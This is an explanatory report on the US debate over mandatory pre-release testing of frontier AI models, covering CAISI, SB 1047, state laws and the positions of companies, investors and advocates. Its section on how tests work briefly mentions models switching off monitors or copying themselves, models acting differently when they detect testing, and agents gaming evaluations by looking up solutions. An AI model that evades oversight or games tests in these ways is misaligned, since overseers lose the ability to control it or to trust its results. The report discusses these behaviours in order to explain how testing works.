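# Mandatory federal testing of frontier AI: the positions of companies, investors, civil-rights groups and safety advocates, 2023 to 2026

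## What a federal testing mandate is and who takes part in the debate

A federal testing mandate would be a United States law requiring the developers of the most capable AI models to have those models tested for dangerous abilities, usually before the public can use them. As of December 2026, no federal law requires this. Several bills are before Congress, and three states have passed weaker laws. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, tests models that companies choose to offer it.

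The debate dates from 2023, when OpenAI, which had released the chatbot ChatGPT the year before, called for the government to license powerful models. Federal policy later turned against regulation, then partly back toward it in 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, traces the latest change to April 2026. That month, the developer Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House briefly considered having the government review such models before release, and in June it settled on a voluntary review.

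Lawyers and legislators call the most capable general-purpose models at a given time "frontier models". US bills usually identify them by the amount of computation used in training, the cost of training or the developer's revenue. These measures indicate danger only roughly, but an official can check them before anyone tests the model.

### How a test works

The public can reach a closed model only through its developer's servers, so only the developer can give a tester access before release. Agreements that CAISI signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 cover testing both before and after release, and the developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests.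 Testers can measure how hard the safeguards are to bypass, then use a version without them to learn what the model could do for someone who had bypassed them or stolen the model.

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so testers don't need permission once it is released. By then, however, no one can recall the model. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI assessed it afterwards, according to the website of CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

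Cyber tests are the most direct. The tester gives the model control of a computer on a closed practice network and scores it on whether it finds a flaw, exploits it and reaches a hidden file. Nobody can safely test for biological weapons that way, so testers instead use exam questions about laboratory methods or experiments with a harmless task of similar difficulty. In these experiments, one group works with the model and another with only a search engine, and the gap between the two groups' results is the model's "uplift". NIST has published a draft guide to measuring uplift, open for comment until February 22, 2027.

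Tests for loss of control check whether a model acts against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot easily stop. The tester gives the model a task and a chance to misbehave while doing it, such as by switching off a monitor or copying itself to another machine.

There is no agreed list of what to test, so two laws could both require "testing" and produce rather different tests. CSIS found that all the US state bills it compared cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that most also cover loss of control. CAISI's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples and does not mention loss of control.

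A test that finds a dangerous ability is stronger evidence than a test that finds none, because the model has shown the ability under known conditions. Suppose a tester gives a model 100 independent attempts at an attack and all of them fail. A model that succeeds on average once in a hundred tries would still fail all 100 about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). At the usual 95% confidence level, the result is compatible with a true success rate of nearly 3%, which would be enough for an attacker who can run the model thousands of times.

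Apart from statistical error, a test can underestimate what a model can do in practice. The tester may lack the skill, tools or time that a determined attacker would bring, and a developer or user may improve the model after the test. Some models can also tell when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. A test can overestimate ability if the model cheats, a problem covered in a post on agent evaluations on CAISI's research blog. For example, an agent that looks up the published solution to an exercise gets a high score without having the skill.

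A test result also doesn't establish how much danger is too much. According to CSIS's comparison, the current US bills define a catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, but there is no settled method for working out what score on a hacking exercise corresponds to that much harm. The lack of a method matters a great deal if a bad score can keep a product off the market, and little if the only consequence of a test is a published report.

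### Five degrees of obligation

Proposals differ most in how strictly they bind developers and can be grouped into five levels. Three bills pending in Congress in December 2026 (the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act) belong to the two strictest.

| Degree | What the developer must do | What the government can do about a bad result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Publishing one's own results | Publish a safety plan and its own findings | Punish a failure to publish | California's SB 53 |
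| 2. Voluntary government testing | Nothing, though it may offer a model | Advise the developer | CAISI's agreements |
| 3. Mandatory evaluation, no veto | Submit the model to an outside test | Publish the findings or pass them on | Nearest case: Illinois's SB 315, with private reviewers |
| 4. Mandatory evaluation with a blocking power | Submit the model, then release it unless the government objects | Stop or reverse the release | FRONTIER Act, SAFE AI Act |
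| 5. Pre-approval or licensing | Wait for permission | Refuse or withdraw permission | MONITOR Act |

The placement of the bills is based on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. All three bills would let the government block a dangerous model, but only the MONITOR Act would require approval for every advanced model.

The government can stop a release under either a blocking power or pre-approval. If it does nothing, the developer can release the model under a blocking power but must wait under pre-approval. A slow or short-staffed regulator would therefore let some dangerous models through under a blocking power and delay harmless ones under pre-approval. Much of the disagreement over licensing is about which of these mistakes is worse.

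A mandate of any strength could have either the government or independent organizations run the tests. Hashim and colleagues note that the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, while the other two bills rely on independent organizations.

CAISI's testing is legally voluntary, but Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's approval requirement as in effect a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. According to CSIS, the government also used an export control directive on June 12, 2026, to cut off non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

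Readers learn little from hearing that a company "supports regulation" unless they also know how strict the regulation would be. The phrase covers both OpenAI's 2023 call for licensing and, at the opposite end of the scale, a company's acceptance of a duty to publish a safety plan that it wrote itself.

Two alternatives lie outside the scale because neither requires anyone to test a model before release. One is liability after harm, under which a developer can release any model but must pay damages if it injures someone. Officials don't have to predict which models are dangerous, and the developer, who knows the model best, has a reason to be careful. Liability works less well for catastrophes, because the damages could exceed what the company is worth and victims may struggle to prove that the model was the cause. Liability can also accompany testing, and the SAFE AI Act would make developers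 liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

The other alternative is to regulate particular uses. Legislators would set rules for AI in areas such as hiring, lending or medicine and leave the underlying model alone. The argument for this is that the same model can be harmless in one use and harmful in another, and that agencies already police many of these uses. This approach works well for a bank, because regulators can find it and revoke its license, but it does much less about an anonymous attacker who is already breaking the law.

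### What CAISI is

The federal government has so far done all its testing through CAISI, a part of NIST, or alongside it. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established as CAISI in June 2025. Its official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, probably because of a presidential order of September 29, 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes that order as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The older abbreviation remains in use.

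CAISI cannot require anyone to hand over a model. It relies on agreements, the first of which were made with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Its staff lead unclassified tests, assess foreign models and work out test methods with the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies. They also have to promote AI, and slides from NIST (2026) list support for the "diffusion and adoption of AI throughout the U.S. economy" first among CAISI's focus areas. Anyone who proposes to make CAISI's tests compulsory has to consider whether one office should both promote an industry and judge its products.

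CAISI's capacity and independence are also in doubt. No statute establishes the center, although a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 that would, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In a letter the same month, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) credited CAISI with showing the public how leading Chinese models compare with American ones. Yet administration officials had just told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

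In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. By November the center was "tiny", had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), which carried an Associated Press story. The draft guide on uplift came out under the center's new name, however, so the halt was not total. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which carried the same story, adds that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

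### The law as it stands

Congress has not legislated, though eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026. None of them had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have promised the White House that they will each hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

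Some states have gone further. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers to publish a safety framework and to disclose whether they used an outside auditor. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, requires similar disclosures and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026, requires outside review.

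That last requirement has been hard to pass. According to CSIS, earlier versions of both the California and New York bills contained it, but legislators in both states removed it, in New York after fierce opposition. Requiring a federal tester with a veto would go considerably further than requiring a private auditor, which both states dropped even though their governors were willing to sign AI safety laws.

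### Who takes part

Seven groups outside government do most of the arguing.

- The leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, would have to submit their models, and they risk delay and the exposure of trade secrets. They could gain public trust and a single national rule, and critics suspect them of wanting more: Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated put the company's business interests ahead of safety.
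- Venture investors, most prominently the firm Andreessen Horowitz, own stakes in startups, which the firm calls "Little Tech". They expect the fixed costs of compliance to fall hardest on small companies, and they warn of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to suit themselves.
- Open-source developers and companies that release open-weight models have the most to fear from a rule that holds the original developer responsible for every later modification. They cannot withdraw a model after release, so for them everything depends on what the law demands beforehand.
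- Trade associations speak for many companies at once, including businesses that only buy AI. Their members would gain most from preemption, the overriding of state laws by a federal one, because it would spare them from complying with each state separately.
- Security think tanks have no model to sell, and want officials to learn of a dangerous capability before an adversary does. One of them, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), asks for verifiable evidence in place of faith in institutions.
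- Civil-rights groups are concerned with harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination by software that screens job applicants or tenants. A mandate could help them if it covered those harms, and could cost them attention and enforcement money if it covered only catastrophes.
- AI safety advocates want the government to prevent disasters that they think competing companies will not prevent alone. In a letter to Senate leaders that ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, published in September, they and several consumer groups asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. They also asked Congress to leave states free to go further, since a weak federal law that canceled the state ones could leave them worse off than no federal law at all.

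## 2023: leading developers ask Congress for licensing

On May 16, 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee to regulate companies like his. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the industry, also testified. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation, according to a rush transcript of the hearing (Hendrix, 2023).

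### What Altman asked for

In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) said cautiously that the government "should consider" licensing or registration requirements for models above a threshold of capabilities, along with incentives to comply. This wording left room for registration alone, which would let officials know that a model exists but give them no way to refuse it. In his spoken opening, Altman left out registration but said only that the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements. He was more direct under questioning. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether tools like his should need a license, Altman replied that OpenAI had been calling for this, and he agreed that the licensing agency should be able to take a license away.

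Altman described his proposal most fully when Senator John Kennedy asked what rules each witness would impose if they were king or queen for a day. Altman said he would form a new agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to withdraw a license. A model would have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would then audit the model against the safety standards.

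Kennedy then asked in writing for the list of tests. Altman (2023), in *Questions for the Record*, replied on June 22 by describing how OpenAI decided on its own releases, but gave no list. The company sometimes set numerical targets, such as how often a model must refuse in a given category of risk. At other times it asked whether its understanding of the risks had "converged" to a stable point. A company can manage its own releases that way, but an agency that refused a license on such grounds would struggle to defend the decision in court. Altman himself said researchers were still trying to develop the pass marks he was calling for.

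The threshold for requiring a license was also unsettled. Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that a limit on the amount of computation used in training would be easiest to set, though officials would have to change it as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, and suggested two abilities: helping to create new biological agents, and manipulating people's behavior or beliefs. Manipulation would be an awkward threshold because ordinary chatbots can already persuade people. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* noted that nobody had explained how licensing would fit with the First Amendment, which protects computer code as speech.

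Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that Congress could create ten such agencies and the companies would still easily outmaneuver them if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise.

### Microsoft adds the data centers

Nine days later, Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, published *Governing AI* (2023), a policy blueprint that endorsed Altman's call and a new regulator to carry it out. Developers would notify the regulator before large training runs and assess their models for dangerous capabilities. Internal and outside experts would test each model before release, and monitoring would continue afterwards. Microsoft argued that American developers had so far held themselves to high standards, but that society should not depend on their self-restraint. It added that, despite rigorous testing, developers had sometimes learned the limits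 of a model's abilities only by releasing it to some users.

Microsoft also wanted AI data centers to need licenses. An agency that licensed only developers, as Altman proposed, would need a way to detect an unlicensed company training a powerful model. Training at that scale takes a huge number of specialized chips, so data center operators are well placed to notice it. Under Microsoft's plan, operators would help the regulator confirm that developers held the right licenses, and might report unusually heavy computation.

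By September, Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, had proposed a framework that included licensing under an independent oversight body. Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) backed it.

### Anthropic asks for compulsory tests

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, appeared before the same subcommittee on July 25. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) argued that no new model should reach users until it had passed "a rigorous battery of safety tests", some of them during training. The tests would start with national security risks such as the misuse of biology and could also cover bias, privacy and a system's ability to escape control. He suggested that NIST oversee the process and did not ask for a license. But developers could not release a model that failed, so the plan was about as strict as licensing each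 model.

Amodei's main evidence came from biology. Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether language models could help with steps in causing biological harm that a person cannot learn from Google or textbooks. The models of the time could fill in some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from this, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would be able to fill in all of the steps within two to three years unless developers added safeguards. Because the details were sensitive, he described the study only in outline and offered senators a private briefing. The public therefore had little way to check the finding or the extrapolation.

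The extrapolation rested on how fast the inputs to AI were growing. Amodei estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was rising two- to fivefold each year, that chip speed doubled every one to two years, and that algorithms became twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these figures imply a 6- to 20-fold annual increase. A rule written for 2023's models could be out of date before an agency was ready to enforce it, and he urged Congress to legislate for the technology that would exist two or three years later.

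Amodei acknowledged that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, and said this "may be a necessary outcome". He wanted models to pass tests before release, but he called the science of testing immature because it was hard to learn everything a model might do wrong without releasing it widely. To address this, he proposed funding research on measurement alongside the mandate.

### Google, Meta and IBM hold back

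Google preferred to spread AI oversight across existing agencies. OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI* (2023), which summarizes a Washington Post report, describes a plan in which NIST would give technical guidance and other agencies would oversee AI, with no single AI regulator. NIST has no regulatory powers, so it could only advise. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, nonetheless called licensing for large models worth exploring.

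Meta showed its preferences mostly through its products. In July 2023 it released Llama 2 as an open-weight model, so no agency could have recalled it by withdrawing a license. Axios (2024) reported that Microsoft and OpenAI, whose systems were largely closed, had led much of the discussion of AI in Washington, while Meta and Google had been promoting more open systems.

IBM openly opposed licensing at the May hearing. Montgomery asked for "precision regulation", which meant regulating uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Under her proposal, Congress would define the high-risk uses and apply the strictest rules to them. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system and, for high-risk uses, assess how the system performed on tests for bias and other harms. A bank that used AI to approve loans might have to carry out such an assessment, but the developer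 of the underlying model would not need permission to release it.

In addition to the usual case for regulating uses, Montgomery argued that building a new agency should not delay action on harms that were already happening. Senator Mazie Hirono objected that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, and she doubted that rules based on use could separate the two. Senator Christopher Coons pointed out that the existing regulators lacked money and legal powers, and Montgomery agreed.

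She made other concessions as well. According to Hendrix's transcript, she told Graham that she did not think a new agency was necessary, though some AI tools might need a license. Later, when Senator Cory Booker asked whether she could imagine the need for a specialized agency, she said "absolutely".

On the five degrees of obligation, the companies were far apart.

| Company | Nearest degree in 2023 | Basis |
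|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 (licensing) | Altman's answers to senators; registration alone would be much weaker |
| Microsoft | 5 (licensing) | Licenses for both models and data centers |
| Anthropic | 5 (pre-approval) | No release until the model passes the required tests |
| Google | Mostly outside the scale | Existing agencies oversee AI with guidance from NIST; licensing left open |
| Meta | 2 (voluntary testing), loosely | A promise to the White House in July, with no government tester |
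| IBM | Outside the scale | Rules for high-risk uses, with some licensing conceivable |

### Concern or a protected market

The companies that wanted licensing gave roughly the same reason, that future models could do great harm and not every developer could be trusted to be careful. Microsoft wrote that some people would use AI as a weapon and others would underestimate the safety problems. Altman told the senators that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Anyone who believes this has reason to prefer a law to voluntary promises, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind a less careful one.

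Skeptics saw a commercial motive, since a license can keep competitors out. At the hearing, Marcus warned of regulatory capture through requirements that only the big companies could meet. Hawley said agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and proposed letting injured people sue AI companies instead. The investor Marc Andreessen soon accused the large developers of wanting a government-protected cartel. Quartz gave the milder explanation that a company expecting regulation benefits from welcoming it and helping to write it.

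Altman's and Microsoft's statements are partial evidence that they were not trying to burden small rivals, since a company with that aim would presumably want the rules to cover those rivals. Altman told Senator Peter Welch that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and he warned against any rule that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not. He wanted a lighter framework for startups, researchers and open-source developers. Microsoft aimed its licenses at a "small number" of very advanced models and said that developers could build and license their own data centers.

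Amodei is the exception, because he wrote that legislation could mandate tests "for all models" and mentioned no exemption for small developers. Elsewhere in the testimony he referred to "new and more powerful models", so he may not have meant every model, but he didn't specify there where he would have drawn the line.

An exemption is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it would protect a startup only until its model crossed the threshold. The startup would then need permission from an agency whose standards its established competitors had helped to write. Microsoft offered to help governments define the threshold and the requirements for a license. Altman preferred a threshold based on capabilities, regardless of company size, and in his June answers he listed the burden on smaller firms among the open questions. When Booker asked about the industry's concentration in a few companies,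 Altman saw dangers but also the benefit of having fewer developers to monitor.

Altman told Hirono that licensing was for much more powerful future systems and that the models of the time did not need it, so OpenAI could have kept selling everything it then sold. An Associated Press report on the hearing, carried by Fortune (2023), found no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules. Amodei's testimony is harder to dismiss as empty talk, since he told senators that the standards he wanted might hold back the whole industry, including his own company.

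Marcus, a critic of OpenAI, told the subcommittee that Altman's fear was plainly sincere. It may well have been, but a sincere person can still favor rules that suit his company. The texts rule out the charge that OpenAI and Microsoft wanted every AI startup to need a license. They leave open the narrower suspicion that the leading developers would have been comfortable with a frontier that few others could enter. Altman opposed government approval when he testified again in 2025, which also makes it hard to treat his 2023 answers as a settled conviction.

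### Promises and a reporting duty

Congress passed no licensing law. Instead, the White House announced on July 21, 2023, that it had obtained voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The seven companies promised internal and external testing of their most powerful new models before release, including for biological and cyber risks.

The effect of the commitments depended on how each company interpreted them. Microsoft (2023) said that independent experts would test any new, highly capable model it trained itself, including for dangerous capabilities, and that it would share summaries with "key stakeholders". For the OpenAI models it sold through its cloud service, it promised only to refer customers to OpenAI's own test results. The commitments did not set a score that models had to reach. Amodei, whose company had signed, told the Senate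 four days later that legislation could go further by making the tests compulsory and requiring models to pass.

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI that required reporting but not licenses. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the model's parameters, and the results of their safety tests. This duty was closest to the first degree of obligation, except that developers reported to the government and not to the public. The order gave officials no power to stop a release because of bad test results.

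The duty came from an executive order, not a statute, so the next president could end it without Congress. Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

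## 2023 to 2025: investors and open-source developers argue against pre-approval

Venture investors and open-source developers mainly fought SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 and Governor Newsom vetoed that September. Neither group had testified beside Altman in May 2023, and Congress passed no licensing law for them to oppose. SB 1047 did not require licensing, but opponents used most of their arguments against licensing on it, so the bill is useful for seeing which of those arguments also work against a weaker law.

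### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Before training, the developer had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down and write a safety protocol that included a testing procedure. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a biological weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would check the developer's compliance every year.

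The bill required no official approval. Developers would run the tests and judge the results, and the state's attorney general would enforce the law. Of the five degrees of obligation, the bill is closest to mandatory evaluation without a veto. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, supported it as the "bare minimum" and noted that it had no licensing regime. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, made the same point by contrasting his bill with the licensing that Altman had recommended.

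### Protection for incumbents

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), attacked licensing two months after Altman's testimony. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'* (Confino, 2023) reports that he compared supporters of AI regulation to the "Baptists" and "bootleggers" of the Prohibition era. The Baptists sincerely believed alcohol was ruining the country, while the bootleggers made fortunes from the ban. In Andreessen's view, the big AI companies were bootleggers who wanted "a government-protected cartel", with so much compliance work that nobody could enter the business without "fleets of lawyers". He cited the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis. He said lawyers and lobbyists had largely shaped it and the biggest banks had remained dominant.

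In *The Little Tech Agenda*, published on July 5, 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) turned the complaint into a political program. They argued that successful companies "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by seeking laws that newcomers cannot meet. They said their firm would support politicians who helped startups and oppose those who did not, regardless of party or any other issue. They wrote very little about AI, accusing regulators of preparing to hobble it as they had hobbled blockchain, and did not discuss safety testing.

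*The Little Tech Agenda is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, replied that the firm was protecting its portfolio from consumer protection law. The firm certainly has such an interest. Andreessen also sat on the board of Meta, which was releasing open-weight models, so his opposition to licensing suited at least one large incumbent too.

SB 1047 provides some evidence against the argument that safety rules protect incumbents, whatever the motives of those who make it. Incumbents would be expected to support rules that protect them, but trade groups for the industry's largest companies opposed the bill from its introduction, months before startup investors became vocal, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. Anthropic sent Wiener a letter offering to support the bill if he amended it, and asked him to replace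 enforcement before any harm had occurred with a system that deterred carelessness. It eventually judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it still found parts "concerning or ambiguous", according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

The incumbents' response to SB 1047 is evidence against the claim that they devised the bill to keep rivals out. It is weaker evidence about licensing, because an agency that can refuse permission can exclude a newcomer altogether, while SB 1047 would mostly have given the incumbents more work.

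### Fixed costs and small firms

A safety protocol, an outside audit and legal advice cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one. Colin McCune, a16z's head of government affairs, asked in the firm's September 2025 podcast *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* how five people in a garage could follow rules designed for thousand-person compliance teams. Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, said many of the startups it funds have no general counsel. a16z's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* adds that such companies have to take engineers off the product to deal with a new law.

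Suppose a testing law costs every developer $2 million a year. That would be 20% of the budget of a firm that spends $10 million a year, but only 0.02% for a firm that spends $10 billion. If the law covers everyone, the investors are right that it would burden small firms more relative to their size.

A size threshold changes the result:

| Illustrative firm | $2 million as a share of spending, if the law covers everyone | The same share under SB 1047's main threshold |
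|---|---|---|
| Spends $10 million a year | 20% | 0%, because it cannot afford a $100 million training run |
| Spends $100 million a year, nearly all on one model just over the threshold | 2% | 2% |
| Spends $10 billion a year and trains a covered model | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied to Wiener in an August 2 letter that the $100 million threshold was "largely meaningless" because even early-stage startups routinely had training costs above it. As evidence, the firm cited startups that had raised well over $100 million. But the bill counted the computing cost of training a single model, and a company can raise far more than $100 million without training a model that expensive.

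The letter also warned that the threshold would catch more companies over time. It cited an estimate that the computation used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year, or tenfold about every 20 months. It also cited the export controls of the 1990s, whose definition of a supercomputer would cover a modern phone. This would be a serious problem for a threshold based only on operations, but SB 1047 also had a cost test. The bill would have stopped applying to training runs of 10^26 operations once they cost less than $100 million.

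Startups had more reason to worry about the rule for fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model. Under the final text, a company became responsible as a developer if it fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, 3 × 10^25 cost about $30 million, and the illustrative $2 million would add nearly 7%. As computing became cheaper, the same fine-tuning could cost little more than $10 million, and the $2 million would add nearly 20%. Few startups fine-tune on that scale, but those that do are often trying to catch up with the leaders.

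Officials can also change a threshold. Starting in 2027, SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the number of operations but not the dollar amounts. A later legislature could have changed both.

Startups that never train a large model may still depend on one. Its developer could pass on compliance costs to them, or a delayed release could hold up their products. Andreessen Horowitz feared that the attorney general would get a covered model shut down, cutting off every business built on it. For most startups, losing access to a model is a more realistic danger than having to pay for an audit.

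Thresholds also do little for a startup that wants to join the leaders. Perault said that people often reassure him that a rule would apply to only three or five companies, but that his firm doesn't want a market with so few companies at the frontier. In a letter to the speaker of California's Assembly, House Science Committee Democrats argued that a law covering only a few major firms would give those firms a chance to influence how it was administered. Still, SB 1047 would have added only modestly to the cost of catching up, since a startup with $100 million for one training run can probably find $2 million for compliance.

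### Harmful use or model development

The investors proposed regulating the use of AI instead of its development. Perault complained that people hear this as a call for no regulation. He wanted prosecutors and regulators to enforce consumer protection, civil rights and criminal laws against anyone who used AI to break them. In its letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz argued that a law aimed at AI developers would add little because federal law already bans biological weapons and large-scale cyberattacks. The startup accelerator Y Combinator wrote that responsibility for misuse should rest with "those who abuse these tools", in a letter quoted in Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024).

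SB 1047 did regulate development, and some of its duties began before training. Rules about use do little against an attacker who already ignores the law. They also have trouble with some of the harms the bill covered, because there might be no criminal to punish. The bill's definition of critical harm included a model acting with little human oversight and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. In that case, the user may have asked for something harmless.

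In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) objected that neither firm had offered another way to reduce the risk of catastrophe. He also noted that people injured by a model can already sue its developer under ordinary tort law, which has no $100 million threshold. Andreessen Horowitz replied that contracts between developers and users usually limit such claims, and cited a California case about purely economic losses. This may be true for a customer whose software fails, but someone killed in an attack on a power grid would have had no contract with the developer.

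The use-based approach is stronger for ordinary harms. Daniel Jeffries, who runs the startup Kentaurus AI, told Fortune (2024) that he would rather discuss self-driving cars, autonomous weapons or scammers who clone a relative's voice. A voice scam has a victim and is a known offense, and there is time to learn from the first cases, so legislators can deal with it without requiring tests of every model in advance.

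### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight developers had a separate objection because they cannot recall a model or control what others do with it. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* said the bill would make developers guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) predicted that open models near the frontier would gradually be phased out, and said researchers rely on open models to study how AI works and how to make it safer.

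Wiener made some concessions to these critics. The final text required "reasonable care", a much weaker standard than a guarantee. The shutdown duty covered only models the developer still controlled, not copies on other people's computers.

The main difficulty remained. The developer still had to consider what modified copies might do, and could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that a copy would cause critical harm. A company with a closed model can reduce that risk with filters, monitoring and account bans, but an open-weight developer has to assume that someone will remove the safeguards. If the model is dangerous enough without them, reasonable care could mean not publishing it.

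Opponents saw this as discrimination against open models. But the fact that open models can't be recalled is also the best reason to test them before release. The disagreement is therefore about whether a given open model would let people do much more harm than they already can. The bill partly addressed this by excluding harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

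Open-source organizations were less hostile to the bill than investors such as Andreessen Horowitz, which called it unnecessary and unconstitutional. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener on August 8 that they supported the goal of responsible AI development but wanted changes to the bill to protect the open-source community. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, EleutherAI is a nonprofit research group that has released open models, and Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing such models. Mozilla (2024) also welcomed its "open and constructive dialogue" with Wiener's staff and described both benefits and risks of the bill.

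Mozilla still objected to the bill's final version. As the bill went to Newsom, Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) asked him to consider the "serious harm" it might do to open source and to pursue alternatives aimed at concrete risks. By September, Mozilla and Andreessen Horowitz both opposed the bill, although the open-source groups wanted it improved and the investors wanted it defeated.

### Losing to China

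In its August letter, Andreessen Horowitz wrote that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" and that this was the worst time to burden American developers. McCune later compared AI licensing to nuclear regulation. He said the United States had built only two or three new nuclear plants in 50 years under that regulation, which nobody had intended, and that it would "lose to China" if AI went the same way.

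The nuclear comparison is a fair warning about pre-approval, where an agency can stop a project by failing to act. It fits SB 1047 badly, because the bill let developers release a model without government approval once they had finished their own assessment and put reasonable safeguards in place.

The harm from a delay depends on its length and on the size of the American lead, and Andreessen Horowitz estimated neither in its letter. If the lead were six months, a two-week test would use up less than a tenth of it, but a year-long licensing process would exceed it. A developer that already tests its models before release might lose no time.

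SB 1047 could even have helped to preserve a US lead, because it would have required developers to protect their models against "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for skilled, well-funded attackers who often work for governments. The theft of a model would reduce that lead more than a short test would.

An American law is hard to enforce against a Chinese developer that publishes its models for anyone to download. Wiener said his bill applied to every developer doing business in California, wherever it was based, but Andreessen Horowitz found no such provision in the text. Even if Wiener was right, a foreign developer with no business in the state could have ignored the tests, and Californians could still have downloaded its model.

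### Tests that cannot yet decide a release

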